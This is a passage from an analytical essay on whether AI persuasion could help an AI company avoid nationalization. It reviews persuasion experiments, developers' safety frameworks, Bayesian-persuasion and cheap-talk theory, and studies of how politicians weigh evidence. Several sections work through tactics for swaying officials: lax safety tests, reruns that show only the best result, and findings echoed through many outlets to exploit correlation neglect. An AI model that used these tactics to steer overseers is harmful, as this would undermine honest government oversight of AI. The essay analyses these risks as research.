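These results are weaker evidence about how persuasive AI could become in other settings. The researchers had not preregistered their search for an explanation, and they didn't train any model to persuade. They accept that such training could raise the ceiling, which they estimate at about 12 percentage points. Readers of a 200-word message also can't argue back, and a bigger model may have more of an advantage when they can.

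### Better training and better instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested that possibility in the large British study that Simon described, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

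| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

For comparison, conversations with the leading models of the time moved people by 10.6 pp, according to the journal manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues.

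Size helped a little more reliably than it had with single messages, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only 1.6 percentage points. At that rate, gaining ten more points would take about two million times as much computing power. Among commercial models alone, size had no reliable benefit. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

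The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. Within eight months OpenAI had released a much more persuasive version, though it had not told the researchers what it changed. This is the best reason to doubt that persuasion levels off as models improve, because developers can improve a model a great deal without making it bigger.

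The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This worked well for open models with basic chat training but added little to commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. With this method, a Llama model of 8 billion parameters did about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If persuasion levels off, a company's opponents would therefore benefit too, because they could come close to its best model with a small, cheap one.

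Telling a model to present facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points. Two methods that human campaigners use, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (long, sympathetic conversation), worked less well than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Personalization added less than half a point, and no version of it added more than one point. In the simplest version, the AI received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In the others, the researchers also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and political party, when training the AI.

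The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to be the least accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the researchers told models to use information, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims probably just makes more mistakes.

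The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best model, training, instructions and personalization would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them inaccurate. A congressional committee's staff would probably catch some of these errors.

A year later, the AI in the 2026 experiments made 37 claims per conversation and moved people by 13.9 percentage points. It made more claims than the AI in the earlier study but had no larger effect, as we would expect if persuasion were levelling off. But the two studies used different issues, so this comparison is weak evidence.

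### What ten more points would take

The 2026 experiments allow a more direct, but only illustrative, calculation. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues limited to human length and speed made about 12 claims per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and moved people 4.2 percentage points further. That is log₂(37/12) ≈ 1.62 doublings, so each doubling came with about 2.6 points. To gain ten more points at that rate, the AI would need 37 × 2^(10/2.59) ≈ 540 claims per conversation.

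The unrestricted AI made its 37 claims in about 1,900 words. At the same density, 540 claims would take about 28,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading. Few officials would read that much from a company that was lobbying them.

This estimate is rough even if the method is sound, because it rests on only two conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.2 percentage point difference runs from 2.8 to 5.5, so the number of claims needed could be anywhere from about 290 to 2,100.

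The calculation also assumes that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims. A logarithmic curve fits the 13 groups in the first two experiments well. But in the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line, in which each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. With that line, the AI would need only 33 more claims, or 70 in all, which a person could read in a quarter of an hour.

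The logarithmic curve is more plausible at these claim counts. The straight line predicts a difference of 7.5 percentage points between 12 and 37 claims, but the researchers observed only 4.2. The straight line also comes from conversations with far fewer claims, 5.6 on average. The logarithmic curve's slope is 0.30 points per claim at about 12 claims and only 0.10 at 37, so the two studies may have measured different parts of the same flattening curve.

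The weakest assumption is that claims cause the persuasion. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than 3 points, but they tied. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average. A future model might learn to make more persuasive claims too, and it could then gain ten points with far fewer than 28,000 words.

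Part of the flattening may come from the rating scale. Someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can move up by only 20 points. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 pp among those who started out fairly favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lack of room may explain some of this difference. An official who strongly favours a takeover has plenty of room to move, so the averages may understate how much AI could shift her view, unless she holds it more firmly than the participants held theirs.

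### Is there a natural ceiling?

Much of the argument about the limits of superhuman persuasion has taken place on internet forums, where people reason mostly from first principles. Sceptics think persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, which a child can learn to play as well as any AI, than chess, in which the best programs are far better than any human. They argue that persuasion depends too much on the audience, the moment and luck. Politicians who look like geniuses have mostly risen once, in one country, at a time that suited them. Some sceptics add that people have been evolving to persuade, and to resist persuasion, for as long as they have had language. People didn't evolve to do higher mathematics in the same way, so AI should surpass them more easily there.

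The experiments partly support these sceptics, because human persuaders differed little from each other. But in the first two experiments, even the best of the 275 human persuaders came 4 points below AI, so the top of the human range was not the limit of persuasion. AI exceeded that range through volume, so its advantage seems to come from delivering more argument rather than from arguing better.

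Sceptics also point out that an AI can practise mathematics or programming against an automatic checker, but can only practise persuasion on people, who are slow and expensive. The 56,283 conversations in the British study yielded a gain of 0.6 percentage points for commercial models, which seems to support the sceptics. But a frontier AI company has far more material, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. People change their minds in some of those conversations, and a company could train on them if it were willing to.

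Those who expect no such ceiling have two main arguments. The first is that almost everyone is open to persuasion by someone, whether a preacher, a salesman or an old friend, so an AI that could play the right part for each listener would be more persuasive than any single human. This argument depends on tailoring messages to the listener, which has added little to their persuasiveness in experiments.

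The second argument is that the easiest way to persuade people is to show them something that really is in their interest. Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate* describes how Lyndon Johnson gained power as Democratic leader partly by learning what each senator wanted and arranging trades, some of them for committee seats. An AI that understood every official's aims might find a compromise that none of them had thought of, such as an inspection regime that gave the Pentagon the access it wanted and left the owners in place. The compromise would be a bargain, but explaining its merits would be persuasion, and officials would have no reason to resist it. This is plausible but untested, and it works only if some option is better than seizure for both the official and the company.

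### Ways around the limit

The experiments measure the effect of a single typed conversation, but a company could also keep talking to an official for months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an AI moved an official by 10 pp every month and 40% of the accumulated effect remained at the next conversation, the total effect would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 pp just after each conversation and fall to 6.7 pp before the next.

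More of the persuasive effect would build up if what remained after each conversation faded more slowly, as the ten-month follow-up suggests it does. But this calculation assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, though by then the official will have heard the best arguments. The power of repeated contact is still conjecture. People who believe in it point to users who have become deeply attached to chatbots after long use, but those users wanted to keep talking, and an official who doesn't can stop.

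The available evidence on voice and video is discouraging for the company. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and other research in which skilled, sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These results don't rule out a large advantage for an AI with a well-chosen voice, but expecting one would be a guess.

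The evidence on tailored messages is similar. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither messages aimed at particular kinds of people nor interaction with the AI had much more effect than a single generic message. The much larger British study found that conversation clearly helped, but it also found that tailoring adds little. Both studies tested tailoring to a person's background and attitudes, though. An AI might do better by tailoring the evidence, such as by running a new safety test for an official who doubts the old ones. This is a guess, but the success of fact-filled conversations makes it a reasonable one.

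Advice that turns out to be right might persuade officials more than any of these. An official who has relied on an AI for a year and found its forecasts accurate has good reason to believe its next one, even without hundreds of claims to support it. But she might not trust its advice on who should own the company, because the AI's maker has an obvious interest in the answer.

A modest advantage in persuasion may be enough if the company uses it on the right person. If its AI wins over the president, or the one adviser the president trusts on technology, then someone other officials already respect can do the rest of the persuading. Unlike the other replies, this one holds even if AI never becomes more persuasive than it is now.

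In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. An advantage of that size would be useful in a single meeting with a hostile adviser. But the participants had nothing at stake, many of them probably returned to their original view later, and the company would still have to identify the right person and get her to listen.

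### How developers treat the risk

AI developers disagree about whether they should track persuasion as a danger. OpenAI did at first, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities. That version graded persuasion from low to critical, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. It planned to handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm and adds a second list, of abilities that need more research. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was on neither list.

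The change doesn't show that OpenAI expects persuasion to level off. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought the company might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or as one its existing rules could cover. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

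In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the level "exploratory" and described experiments on how well AI manipulation works and how readily models attempt it. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

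Neither company's approach seems designed for a developer that uses its own model to persuade the government. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for lobbying, but it is unclear whether the restrictions apply to its own lobbyists. Google DeepMind's threshold might cover a deceptive campaign, but probably not a company that argued truthfully and very effectively against its own nationalization. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. If a model became persuasive enough to sway a government, its developer would probably be the first to know and could decide whether to tell anyone.

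## Can an official be persuaded by a company whose motive is obvious?

Every official who hears an AI company argue against its own nationalization knows what the company wants and can discount what it says. Even so, economists have shown that a speaker with an obvious motive can sometimes persuade a perfectly rational listener, though what the listener believed beforehand limits how often. Real officials also make mistakes, and the most likely mistakes would let a company succeed more often than that limit allows.

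### A safety test designed to persuade

Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is safe in private hands, and will oppose seizure only if her estimate rises to at least 80%. The company offers to run a safety test. It tells her exactly how the test works and binds itself to give her the result, whatever it is.

With a perfectly accurate test, the company would have a 40% chance of persuading the official. It can do better with a slightly lax test that passes the company whenever it is safe and one time in six when it is not. Out of 100 companies like this one, 40 are safe, and all of them pass. The other 60 are unsafe, and 10 of them pass. Since 40 of the 50 that pass are safe, an official who sees a pass should put the chance that the company is safe at 80%, which is just enough for her to oppose seizure. The company now has a 50% chance of persuading her, even though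 she knows the test is lax, knows why the company chose it and reasons correctly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the theory behind this example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In their own example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who designs the investigation well wins convictions in 60% of cases.

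No test can give the company more than a 50% chance with this official. Before she sees the result, she can't rationally expect it to raise her belief on average, because then she should have raised it already. Her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must therefore average 40%. If results that took her to 80% came up more than half the time, the average would be above 40% even if every other result took her to zero. The general limit is:

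highest chance of success = prior ÷ threshold (and never more than 1)

| Prior that the company is safe | Limit if she needs 50% | Limit if she needs 80% | Limit if she needs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 11% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 100% | 87.5% | 78% |

An official who initially sees a 10% chance that the company is safe is very hard to persuade. Even the test most likely to persuade her would pass only one unsafe company in 36, and she would side with the company 12.5% of the time.

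Designing the test also helps the company less than one might think from these figures, because a perfectly accurate test would already succeed 10% or 40% of the time. Designing the test can multiply the company's chances by at most 1.25 (1/0.8) if the official's threshold is 80%, and by at most 2 if it is 50%. An official who demands strong evidence is therefore hard to exploit, even if she lets the company design the test.

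All this assumes that the official will support seizure unless someone changes her mind. If she would support it only after seeing strong evidence of danger, the company already has what it wants and does best to reveal nothing. Most American officials would probably need such evidence now, but a serious incident could quickly change their starting point.

### What a better AI could add

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational listener does better than the best test. No matter how eloquent the company's AI is, it can't exceed the limit if the official reasons correctly and understands where the evidence came from.

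AI could still help the company get close to the limit, for example by estimating an official's prior and threshold from her public record. But a test designed for a threshold of 80% will never win over an official who needs 85%. Robertson studied a version of the courtroom example in which the judge especially dislikes losses, and similarly found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that dislike. The company can guard against underestimating the threshold by designing the test for 85%, which would lower its chance of success only from 50% to 47%.

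AI models can apparently learn this kind of selective disclosure. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to persuade a small Llama model of claims from debate websites and similar sources. Stronger models were more persuasive, and rewarding a model of only 3 billion parameters for changing the listener's mind made it about as persuasive as much larger ones. A group of 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts and checked that the listener changed its mind in sensible ways, but they only judged the conversations. The results therefore show what works on a small language model and may not carry over to a security official.

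It is harder for the company to convince the official that it would hand over a bad result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol any patients. The company doesn't have to promise to reveal everything, as long as it can't fake results and the official knows which test it ran. The outside auditors that the leading AI companies have promised to hire could provide this assurance. But if the companies choose what the auditors examine, they will have some of the prosecutor's power to choose the investigation.

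The official's staff could run their own check. Suppose it catches half of the unsafe companies that pass the first test and never flags a safe one. If the company doesn't expect this check, its chance of success falls from 50% to 45%. If the company does expect it, it can make the first test laxer, so that one unsafe company in three passes. The staff then catch half of those, and the company's chance of success returns to 50%. A surprise check is therefore more useful to the official than one the company expects.

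Selective evidence is less useful when officials are choosing how much control to impose. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician picks a policy on a continuous scale and tries to choose the one that is best for society. The lobbyist wants a mix of that best policy and a fixed extreme. He should reveal everything if he gives more weight to the best policy, and commission no study if he gives more weight to the extreme. A partly revealing study is never his best choice. So a company might design a lax test when officials are deciding whether to seize it, but stay silent when they are only deciding how strict its audits should be.

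### When the company offers only its word

In much lobbying, an executive assures an official that the model is under control without offering any test. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. They found that such a speaker reveals only which broad range the truth lies in, and that talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem was correct.

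A simple version of the model shows why precise claims fail. Suppose the danger from a company is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The official wants a level of control equal to the danger, while the company, which knows the danger, wants control 10 points lower. If she believed exact figures, the company would understate the danger, so she can't believe them. The company can credibly tell her only whether the danger is below or above 70. She then sets control at the middle of that range, which is 35 or 85. At a danger of exactly 70, the company would want control of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85. It therefore prefers 35 when the danger is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about which range the danger is in.

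If the company wanted control only 2 points lower than the official did, it could convey up to five ranges. With a gap of 25 points or more, she could learn nothing from what it said. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, full honesty is possible when interests are identical, and talk is no more informative than babbling when they are directly opposed.

A company that wants to stay private whether or not it is safe would say "we are safe" in either case, so a rational official would learn nothing from hearing it. But the company's executives presumably don't want their model to shut down a power grid, and if they say it might, the official has good reason to believe them, because saying so makes the government control they want to avoid more likely. Admitting one danger might also make the official readier to believe their reassurances about others, so a calculating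 company has a reason to admit something small.

Much real evidence falls between cheap talk and a test whose results are always reported. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose an independent laboratory grades a model's safety from 1 to 5 and lets the company decide whether to publish the grade. A company with a 5 will publish. An official who sees no grade then knows that it is 4 or lower, so a company with a 4 will publish too, to avoid being taken for a 3 or worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and a 2, so an official who sees no grade can conclude that it is a 1. A sceptical official can therefore work out the grade even if the company never volunteers bad news, as long as she knows that a grade exists.

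### When opponents have AI too

The company's opponents could include rival developers, government agencies and campaigners, many of whom may also have capable AI. Even a small, cheap model might give them much of the company's skill at arguing, but they would find it harder to match the company's access to evidence.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence her and whose information she can verify. If she is sophisticated and well informed, she may not need rival advocates. If she is neither, competition between advocates is generally not enough to protect her. But when their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need to be an expert or a sceptic. An official who knows little about AI should therefore want to hear from people who would lose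 if the company stayed private.

A campaign group that wants the official to support seizure could remove the advantage the company gets from its lax safety test, if the group can run any test that the company can. A pass leaves her exactly 80% sure that the company is safe, which is just enough to win her over, so the group needs to add only a little doubt. If she is below 80%, the company gains by revealing more, and if she is at 80% or above but not certain, the group does. They stop only when nothing is left to reveal. The company then wins whenever it really is safe, which is 40% of the time, ten percentage points less than when it alone chose the test.

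This reasoning follows Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), which also shows when competition fails. They call a setting "Blackwell-connected" if each advocate, whatever the others reveal, could alone reveal any additional information that all of them could reveal together. In such a setting, competition never leaves the listener with less information than collusion would, but in other settings it can.

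In their example, two drug makers can each test only their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the better-looking drug, and the rest buy only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal how well their drugs work, each sells to 34%. But a firm that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each firm could also test the other's drug, patients could learn how well both drugs work.

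AI developers are in a similar position, because each knows far more about its own unreleased models than about anyone else's. Each may prefer to stay silent, and all may dislike the precedent of a seizure, so rivals could be poor watchdogs. Campaigners would gladly reveal that a model is dangerous but can't inspect its weights. A government agency with full access to the model could be the equal opponent that the theory requires. The voluntary 30-day review before release gives agencies a little of this access, though a company that feared the result might decline.

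Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no advocate can drown out the others, for example by sending many useless messages. AI makes this assumption doubtful, since its main advantage seems to be the volume of text it can produce. An official who receives 500 pages from each side may read neither. Giving both sides equally good AI would then add to her reading without informing her any better. She might rely on whoever she already trusted, or ask an AI to summarize it all.

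People behaved roughly as the theory predicts in a laboratory experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion* (2021). Adding a second persuader increased the total information revealed and led to better results for the listener, but the persuaders still didn't reveal everything.

### Mistakes that would help the company

The limit on persuasion protects only listeners who, as Kamenica (2019) put it in a review of the field, understand how the information was generated, and an official may not. Suppose the company secretly runs its lax test three times and shows her only the best result. An unsafe company has a 1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 42% chance of passing at least once. She thinks a pass means an 80% chance that the company is safe, but the real chance is about 61%. The company now wins 65% of the time, above the limit of 50%, without forging anything. In Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There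 Is* (2020), many laboratory participants made this kind of mistake, treating the information in front of them as if nothing were missing.

Double counting can do even more damage. A safe company is six times as likely to pass the lax test as an unsafe one, so a pass multiplies the odds that the company is safe by six. An official who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. Suppose she reads about the result in a company briefing and again in a think tank's report that relies on the briefing. If she treats these as separate tests, she multiplies by six twice and reaches 36 to 9, or exactly 80%. The company would then have a 25% chance of persuading her, when it should have at most 12.5%. Enke and Florian Zimmermann found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) that many people treat reports with a shared source as independent.

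AI would make this mistake easier to exploit, because a company could with little effort supply the same finding to lobbyists, friendly academics, trade groups and local employers, each of whom would put it in their own words without having to lie. A careful staff member could trace the claims back to one test, but in a crisis she might have only an afternoon to do it.

The theory also assumes that the official can list the possibilities and give each a probability. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that an economist started by applying the model to persuasive AI, one participant objected that making such a list is practically impossible in most cases. The official may never have considered that a foreign spy might find a seized model easier to steal, or that the engineers might leave for another country. An AI that raises such a possibility may be telling her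 something true, but it isn't changing a belief she already held, so her prior doesn't limit its effect in the same way.

Some mistakes would hurt the company instead. An official who distrusts the industry might ignore a sound test, and a politician's own motives may matter more than any evidence. If the official and the company start with different beliefs, they will also disagree about how likely a test is to succeed. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* analyses this case. A company that is 90% sure it is safe would expect the lax test to succeed 92% of the time, while the official would expect 50%. An overconfident company might therefore volunteer for a test that leads to its seizure.

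### Are people hard to fool?

Psychologists disagree about how often people make such mistakes. Dan Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), proposed that people guard against misinformation by habitually considering whether a speaker is competent and well meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know. The argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners had been easily fooled, they would have done better to stop listening, and human communication would not have lasted.

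Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and demagogues change far fewer minds than most people suppose, and succeed mainly when people already want to hear the message. He also argues that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. If he is right, an official who wants to nationalize a company will notice its motive, look for flaws in its argument and usually keep her opinion. The company would have more success with officials who were already looking for a reason not to act.

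AI's success in the experiments is consistent with Mercier's view, because he accepts that good arguments can change people's minds, and the models mostly offered factual claims and reasons. But many of the claims were false, and participants hardly seemed to notice. People don't seem to be good at checking claims about unfamiliar subjects, and an official without technical staff could have the same difficulty with claims about AI.

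People can be misled even when they know the speaker's motive. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure.

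People therefore seem to know that they should discount what an interested party tells them, but not by how much. Experienced officials have had more practice at this than people guessing at coins, and they often learn later whether a lobbyist misled them. But they have had no such practice with a company that is trying to avoid nationalization.

### Warning people about an AI's motives

In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand reported two experiments on whether a short warning helps, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans rate their political views before and after talking to an AI that tried to change those views. Some participants, chosen at random, first read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

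In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some learned which side the AI would take. The AI argued against each person's initial view, but for people near the middle, the researchers chose its side at random.

Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%), so about half of it remained even though people had read the warning minutes earlier. Telling people exactly what the AI was trying to make them believe had no detectable extra benefit. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5.

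The warnings could have prevented less or more than half of the change. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. But the two averages probably weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

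Nobody in these experiments had a neutral conversation for comparison. People with extreme views often give milder answers when asked again, so some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the persuasion than it appears. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measured people's views only right after the conversation.

The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which suggests that people became warier of persuasion without turning against the technology. But the experiments don't show whether people resisted weak arguments more than strong ones. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. An official who gives half as much weight to everything a company says would make a worse decision if the company were safe.

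Officials already know that an AI company wants to stay private. If knowing about a motive is what protected the participants, officials have the same protection when they talk to the company's AI about a takeover, and it would probably persuade them less than it would an unsuspecting member of the public. The protection may be weaker when the subject seems unrelated to a takeover. An official who has used the same AI for a year to summarize reports may not be thinking about who built it when she asks how other countries have handled a dangerous model.

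## Are legislators and officials harder to persuade than the public?

An official who hears a company argue against its own nationalization can do more than discount its motive. She has staff, colleagues, a party and perhaps a position she has already defended in public. The second of the five claims is that AI would persuade her anyway, and nobody seems to have tested it. A randomized experiment in which an AI tries to persuade officeholders, civil servants or military staff is hard to find, and there may not be one. The closest work, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), describes a test of AI models rather than of politicians. Researchers gave the models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared what they wrote with the official explanations of those bills. Government records don't fill the gap, because the documents that governments release give only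 a limited picture of how chatbots influence their decisions, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

The evidence on officials is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments on whether people, research reports or opinion surveys could persuade politicians, mostly legislators, city councillors and mayors. The politicians reasoned much as other people do, but lobbyists' arguments had no visible effect on them, and they often misread evidence that went against their politics. A company fighting nationalization would often face both problems.

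### Lobbyists who changed nothing

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in which working lobbyists randomly chose which legislators to brief on real legislation. The first took place in 2016 in a southern state legislature with low salaries and few staff. A disabled veteran who had once interned there and now campaigned for other veterans met legislators in their offices and briefed each on four of 16 bills. The researchers then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored.

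The other three experiments took place in a full-time northern legislature. A private college's lobbyist, and later the president of a college trade association, wrote to legislators about higher-education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

| Who made the case | Legislators | Public support without the briefing | Public support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
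| College lobbyist, by email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, by email | 196 | 0% | 0% |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error in the first three experiments allow for a true gain of one to three percentage points, but not much more. Two extra points might be useful to a college lobbyist when so few legislators tweet about his programme, but a company would need far more if a comfortable majority favoured nationalizing it.

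In the college lobbyist's two experiments, every legislator received the request to tweet, but only some also received a one-page research report, so the experiments isolate the effect of the facts. The report explained how the programme worked, pointed out that only half of the previous year's applicants had received money, and claimed that the grants had helped create 10,000 jobs. Legislators who received the report were no more willing to support the programme in public than those who did not.

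The college lobbyist's two experiments covered the same two programmes in successive years, so Camp and colleagues could also study repeated lobbying. Legislators tweeted in 2.4% of cases if the lobbyist had never sent them the research, 3.2% if he had sent it in one year and 1.2% if he had sent it in both. The lower rate after two years is weak evidence against repeated lobbying by a company, because with about 85 cases in the smaller groups, it is the difference between two tweets and one. The value of repeated contact is as uncertain for politicians as for the public.

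In another arm of the southern experiment, a nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave a different group of legislators the same information as the advocate, also in person. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are open to information but wary when it comes from a lobbyist.

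That conclusion fits the theory of interested speakers very well, but this experiment alone is weak support for it. By chance, the staffer got more than his share of two popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, his effect fell to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The gap between the staffer and the advocate could also be due to chance. The evidence for the staffer's influence comes mainly from an experiment the year before, in which legislative briefings had a clearer effect.

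### Evidence that politicians did not want

Politicians' own views can also make them harder to persuade. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 Danish city councillors tables of invented figures and asked which of two providers did better. In one table, the first school had 47 satisfied parents and 9 dissatisfied, and the second had 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied. The first school did better because a larger share of its parents were satisfied, but a hasty reader might choose the second.

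Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, while others saw the same numbers with the labels "public" and "private". Danish politicians argue constantly about whether private firms should provide public services, and the researchers had asked each councillor's opinion on this earlier in the survey. A second experiment, with other councillors, used figures on road maintenance.

With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no clear difference. With the real labels, 84% to 98% of the councillors whose views the correct answer most strongly supported chose it, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views it most strongly contradicted.

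The researchers expected more evidence to help, so in a third experiment they gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures on how well patients recovered from injuries. Every row favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap between its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents grew from 28 points with one row to 50 points with five. The supporters got better at recognising the correct answer, which was the one they liked, while the opponents changed little. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been chance.

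This result is a bad sign for a company whose AI persuades mainly by supplying more claims. An official who strongly favours public ownership might read 37 claims and remember only the three that support her view. But the councillors saw five rows of similar figures rather than 37 different arguments, and the task measured whether they could read a table, not whether they would change a policy. They also had nothing to lose by answering carelessly.

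A more charitable reading of the first two experiments is that a councillor who knows of many bad private schools may reasonably doubt that this one is good. Baekgaard and colleagues consider this less likely, because they had told councillors to judge only by the table. Two of those colleagues, Dahlmann and Petersen, are fairly optimistic about the long run, though a company with six weeks can't wait that long. They argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few politicians can deny unambiguous evidence for years and still keep the credibility they need to win elections.

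Christensen and Moynihan describe how politicians also protect their views by playing down the importance of information that doesn't suit them. They tested a popular remedy, asking people to justify their answers. They gave 889 Danish councillors a similar table about care for the elderly, and told some of them to prepare an argument for someone who disagreed. Councillors who weren't told to do this were right 92% of the time when the correct answer suited them best and 57% when it suited them least. For those who were, the figures were 98% and 44%. Members of the public, by contrast, seemed to become less biased when they had to justify themselves, although that result was weaker.

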